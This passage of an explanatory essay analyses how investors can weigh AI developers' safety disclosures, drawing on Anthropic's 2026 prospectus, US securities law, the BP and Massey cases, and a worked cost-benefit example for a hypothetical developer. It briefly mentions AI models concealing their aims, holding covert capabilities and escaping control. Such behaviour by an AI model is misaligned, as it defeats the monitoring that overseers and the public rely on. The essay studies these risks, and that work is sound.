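Investors can also learn from earlier drafts of a prospectus. Anthropic first submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before publication. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) describes how to compare such drafts to infer which passages the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may have questioned, but warns that some changes have other causes. Investors could do the same for the passages on safety. The SEC also normally publishes its correspondence with a company, no sooner than 20 business days after the prospectus takes effect. However, SEC staff review disclosure and do not assess whether a model is safe. Anthropic had to state on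 the cover that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

### One company, two levels of confidence

Anthropic sounds more confident in its safety documents than in what it told investors.

| Subject | In its safety documents | In the prospectus, its drafts and amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which dangers to test for | "Threat modeling is sufficient" | It may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict |
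| Hidden misbehaviour | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models have become better at concealing their aims |
| Accelerated AI research | A new model is below the threshold | Future models may soon cross it, and the company has been slow to notice acceleration before |
| Slowing down | It will delay if it leads and has "clear evidence" that no rival is close | Frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |

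Most of these pairs are compatible, because a risk report or system card covers particular models, whereas an investor is exposed to every model the company trains while she holds its shares. Anthropic can honestly think its current models are unlikely to hide much and that later ones will be harder to check.

Two documents contradict each other only if they give incompatible accounts of the same fact about the same model at the same time. If Larkfield wrote in its system card that it monitored every conversation with L3, and in its prospectus that it monitored "most" conversations, an investor should ask which was true and give more weight to the prospectus, because mistakes in it are easier to sue over.

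The safety documents remain a better source of evidence than the prospectus. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on whether the model can keep secrets and whether it can reason in ways people cannot read. An investor who finds a warning about concealment in the prospectus can read sections like these to see how far the problem has already developed.

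The statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. thezvi concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Eleven days later he announced the training delay. An investor who had relied only on the passages about frequent releases would have underestimated the chance of a delay, even though Anthropic had disclosed an earlier postponement in the same filing.

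### What American law makes of a safety statement

Investors can sue over a false statement only if it was material. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important, because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing half the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, is an expected loss of $7.5 billion. That is a large sum but only 0.5 per cent of the company's value, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the risk is material.

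The wording matters as much as the subject. The table applies the main rules to sentences that Larkfield might publish.

| Larkfield's sentence | Kind of statement | Likely treatment if it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes first in everything we do" | Vague praise | Courts usually dismiss the claim, because no reasonable investor would rely on it |
| "We monitor every conversation with L3" | Present fact | Investors can sue if the fact is material |
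| "We believe L3 is safe enough to release" | Opinion | Investors can sue if the executives did not believe it, or left out facts that made it misleading |
| "Our filters will stop novices next year" | Forecast | The law often protects it, but the statutory protection does not apply in an initial offering |
| "Our monitoring could fail", when it already has | Hypothetical warning | Some courts treat it as misleading |

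The law on opinions matters most for safety cases, because their main conclusion is usually a judgement. The leading decision is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the US government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead by omission, because investors assume that the company has a reasonable basis for it. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

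Suppose Larkfield states in a prospectus that it believes L3 is safe enough. If one junior tester disagreed, leaving that out would probably not make the opinion misleading, since investors expect some evidence to point the other way. It would be much more serious to omit that Larkfield had run no red-team tests or that its head of safety had advised against release. The safety case would then be important evidence in court, because it records what the company knew and how it reached its view. A thorough safety case can help defend a developer whose honest judgement was wrong, or show that a developer ignored its own findings.

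Liability is strictest for the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a reason to question safety claims before the offering, though they may lack the expertise to do it well.

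The remedy is limited, however. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at the opening price and later sold at $60 would have lost $51.50 a share, but could recover at most $23 under Section 11, which counts only losses below the offer price. The company could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general decline in technology shares. Courts also judge a prospectus by the facts on the date it took effect, so a danger that first appeared in January would not make a November prospectus false.

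Investors who sue over statements outside a prospectus, including system cards and blog posts, mostly have to use Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule, and prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements. A developer that failed some safety tests is therefore harder to sue if it publishes no results than if it publishes only its successes.

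The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection. A listed company is generally protected if it accompanied a forecast with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, presumably because a new company has no public record to check its forecasts against. Judges can still consider warnings when deciding whether a forecast in an offering prospectus was misleading. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the Act's protection for most new forecasts, so an investor should expect bolder predictions in its later statements and rely on them less.

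In a case against Facebook, a federal appeals court covering California and other western states ruled in 2023 that a company can deceive investors by warning of a risk as if it were hypothetical when it has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, then dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic reduced its exposure to such claims by citing real events. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic mentioned recent cybersecurity incidents when discussing what autonomous AI might do. Anthropic also described a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets.

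### What happened after BP and Massey

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company told investors about its progress on "process safety", the prevention of major fires, leaks and explosions. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. Investors sued, alleging that BP had exaggerated its progress.

Judge Keith Ellison of the federal court in Houston dismissed many of the investors' claims in 2012 but let some continue. One of the surviving claims concerned the scope of BP's new safety management system. BP had said the system governed all its projects and sites, but the investors alleged that it did not apply to rigs owned by contractors. The contractor Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon. Somebody can check a statement about which sites a system covers, but not a general commitment to safe operations.

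Even so, Ellison refused in 2014 to let people who had bought BP shares before the spill sue together as a class, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. They wanted compensation for the fall in the share price after the spill, but some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known that the risk was higher. That fall can be much larger than the amount buyers overpaid because the risk was understated. Suppose a disaster would take $30 off a share, and the company has led buyers to think its chance is 1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. They have overpaid by about 30 cents a share (0.01 × $30). A developer that conceals a small increase in catastrophic risk may therefore owe investors very little, even if the catastrophe later costs them half their money.

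During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP told investors that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping, although its internal estimates were much higher. It paid $525 million in 2012 to settle the SEC's case over that figure, and $175 million in 2016 to settle with people who had bought shares after the explosion.

The mining company Massey Energy also promoted its safety record with published figures. Before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, it reported low rates of lost-time injuries, which investors alleged were false. In 2012, a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the investors' claims, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, went on trial over safety violations and over a statement, issued after the explosion, that the company strove to comply with safety rules. In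 2015, the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of making false statements. Prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than investors do, but a statement that a company strives to comply is also hard to prove false.

The closest AI equivalents to Massey's injury rates would be the share of model activity that is monitored, the number of security incidents and safeguards' test scores. An investor can give these figures more weight than declarations about values. But BP and Massey both settled, so neither case proves that a court would ultimately have found the safety statements false.

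### What an investor can find out

An investor can start by checking how often safety reviews delay releases. A company that reports no delays may have very safe models or a weak review. If its review had a 20 per cent chance of delaying each release, ten releases in a row without a delay would happen only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The investor should also ask how long past delays lasted and whether customers waited or went to a rival, because a postponed sale costs much less than a lost one. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had delays in 2026, but neither has published a full count of its reviews and their outcomes.

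An investor also needs to know who can overrule a safety decision. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers better suited to general governance than to AI safety. Ordinary shareholders could not force Anthropic to release a model early or to be more careful, so anyone who buys the shares is relying heavily on the founders' judgement.

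As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws. Directors can therefore legally delay a profitable release, but the duty is too general for an investor to predict how often they will.

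An incident history should include how each incident came to light and how long the company took to disclose it. An incident that the company's own monitoring caught within minutes is a better sign than one a victim found. An incident's financial effect can also reach well beyond lost sales. WGCU reported that Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering after the Hugging Face breach. Rivals' incidents matter too. Anthropic warned that a serious failure at any frontier developer could bring public anger and new rules for all of them.

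A developer's exposure to a suspension depends on how much revenue would stop and which bills would continue. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of its infrastructure spending is fixed. It has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December. If all its models were suspended for three months after that, it would still owe about $9.3 billion under that agreement alone. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive that, but a developer with less cash might not. An investor should also ask how much revenue comes from the newest model, because a regulator is more likely to suspend one model than all of them.

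A company can lose business by keeping its safety rules as well as by breaking them. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

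Finally, the investor should ask how much insurance the company has, which AI-related harms the policies exclude, and whether the insurer examined the safety case. An insurer that lowers its price after reading the case is risking its own money on the argument, which is better evidence than a consultant's favorable opinion. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer will offer cover, shareholders could lose up to the value of their shares, and the people harmed would bear the remaining losses.

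### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus, covering the risks to the public. He traces the original prospectus to the railway manias. A second one would make the developer describe harms to people who will never own its shares. But if nobody could sue over it, the developer could fill it with reassurance, so the law would also have to specify who could challenge a false statement and what they could recover.

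In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made the more modest recommendation that companies in general define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. These rules would suit a bank that uses a chatbot better than a company that trains frontier models, because they would not require companies to disclose anything about thresholds, failed safeguards or delayed releases.

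Mining provides a closer model. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, Congress required listed mine operators to include safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports, and to tell investors within four business days about any official order concerning an imminent danger. Most of this information was already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines covered by the rule with other mines and found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, but also lowered labour productivity by about 0.9 per cent. This was probably because executives and investors paid more attention to the safety figures when they appeared in financial reports.

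An equivalent rule for AI could require a quarterly count of completed safety reviews, releases they delayed or restricted, overruled decisions, and serious incidents in testing and use. Counting would be harder than in mining, where inspectors issue the citations, because AI developers would classify their own incidents. A company could make its figures look better by calling an escape a "test anomaly". Common definitions and an outside audit would reduce this problem but not remove it.

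Listed companies already have to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply when a developer's model breaks into someone else's. Extending it to serious loss of control would be a fairly small change.

Common rules would also remove a penalty for candour. Anthropic complained in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinising it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If every large developer had to report the same figures, a company that admitted more incidents would not automatically look worse than one that had kept quiet. Unlisted developers could still avoid SEC reporting, so securities law cannot replace a safety regulator.

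### When a good review is a bad investment

Suppose Larkfield is considering an extra safety review before each major release. The review has a 20 per cent chance of delaying by two months a model worth $2 billion a month, so its expected cost is:

0.20 × 2 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion

The review also removes a 2 per cent chance of an incident that would cost Larkfield six months of its total sales, which are $5 billion a month:

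0.02 × 6 × $5 billion = $0.6 billion

These sales are plausible, since ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If the same incident would also cost outsiders $50 billion, avoiding it is worth 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion to them.

| | Shareholders | Outsiders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
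| Possible delay | −$0.8 billion | – | −$0.8 billion |
| Incident avoided | +$0.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| Net effect | −$0.2 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$0.8 billion |

An investor who cares only about the value of Larkfield's shares should oppose the review, and a regulator should require it. They can disagree about this even if they agree on every probability, because the investor doesn't count most of the harm. An investor's approval of a safety programme is therefore poor evidence that the programme is strict enough.

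The example treats delayed sales as lost, although many customers would wait, and it counts sales where an investor would count profit. It also ignores what customers lose while they wait. If the model were worth $2 billion a month more to them than they paid for it, the delay would cost them an expected $0.8 billion on top of the lost sales, and the review would no longer be worthwhile overall, so a regulator can't assume that every delay is good for the public.

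An investor might also welcome the news that a model had crossed a safety threshold, while a regulator would treat it as a warning. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have its models improve their successors, and as a claim that the company will lose to rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is meant to detect the same ability that is its main source of future profit.

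Liability for harm narrows the gap by moving some of the outsiders' loss to the company. Larkfield's shareholders are $0.2 billion short of breaking even on the review. If Larkfield expected to pay at least $10 billion of the outsiders' $50 billion loss after an incident, the review would save it at least another 0.02 × $10 billion = $0.2 billion, which would make the review worth doing for shareholders too. But if only one incident in three led to a successful claim, the award would have to be $30 billion to have the same effect. Victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and no court can collect more than the company has.

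Insurance can support or remove this incentive. If an insurer pays the claims and charges every developer the same premium, Larkfield gains nothing by avoiding claims. A lower premium for developers with a good review restores the incentive, so an investor has another reason to ask how the premium is set.

Diversified ownership narrows the gap in another way. An index fund that holds Larkfield probably also holds hospitals, banks and software companies that would suffer in the incident. If the fund owns the same fraction of every listed company, it breaks even on the review when $10 billion of the outsiders' losses would fall on those companies. The threshold is lower if the fund also owns Larkfield's rivals. If half of any sales that Larkfield loses go to those rivals, the delay costs the fund's companies $0.4 billion in expectation, and avoiding the incident saves them $0.3 billion in sales.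 The fund then breaks even when only $5 billion of the outsiders' losses would fall on its other companies.

But such a fund may not have the votes to act on this. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes all public shareholders combined on most matters, and the founders' wealth is probably concentrated in the company. A portfolio's value also leaves out deaths, damage to public services and losses to people who own no shares, so even a perfectly diversified investor would accept more risk than a regulator should.

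Neither liability nor diversification helps if AI kills everyone. In that case, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors gain nothing by correctly pricing a disaster that leaves nobody to collect, so a high share price isn't evidence that they think one is unlikely.
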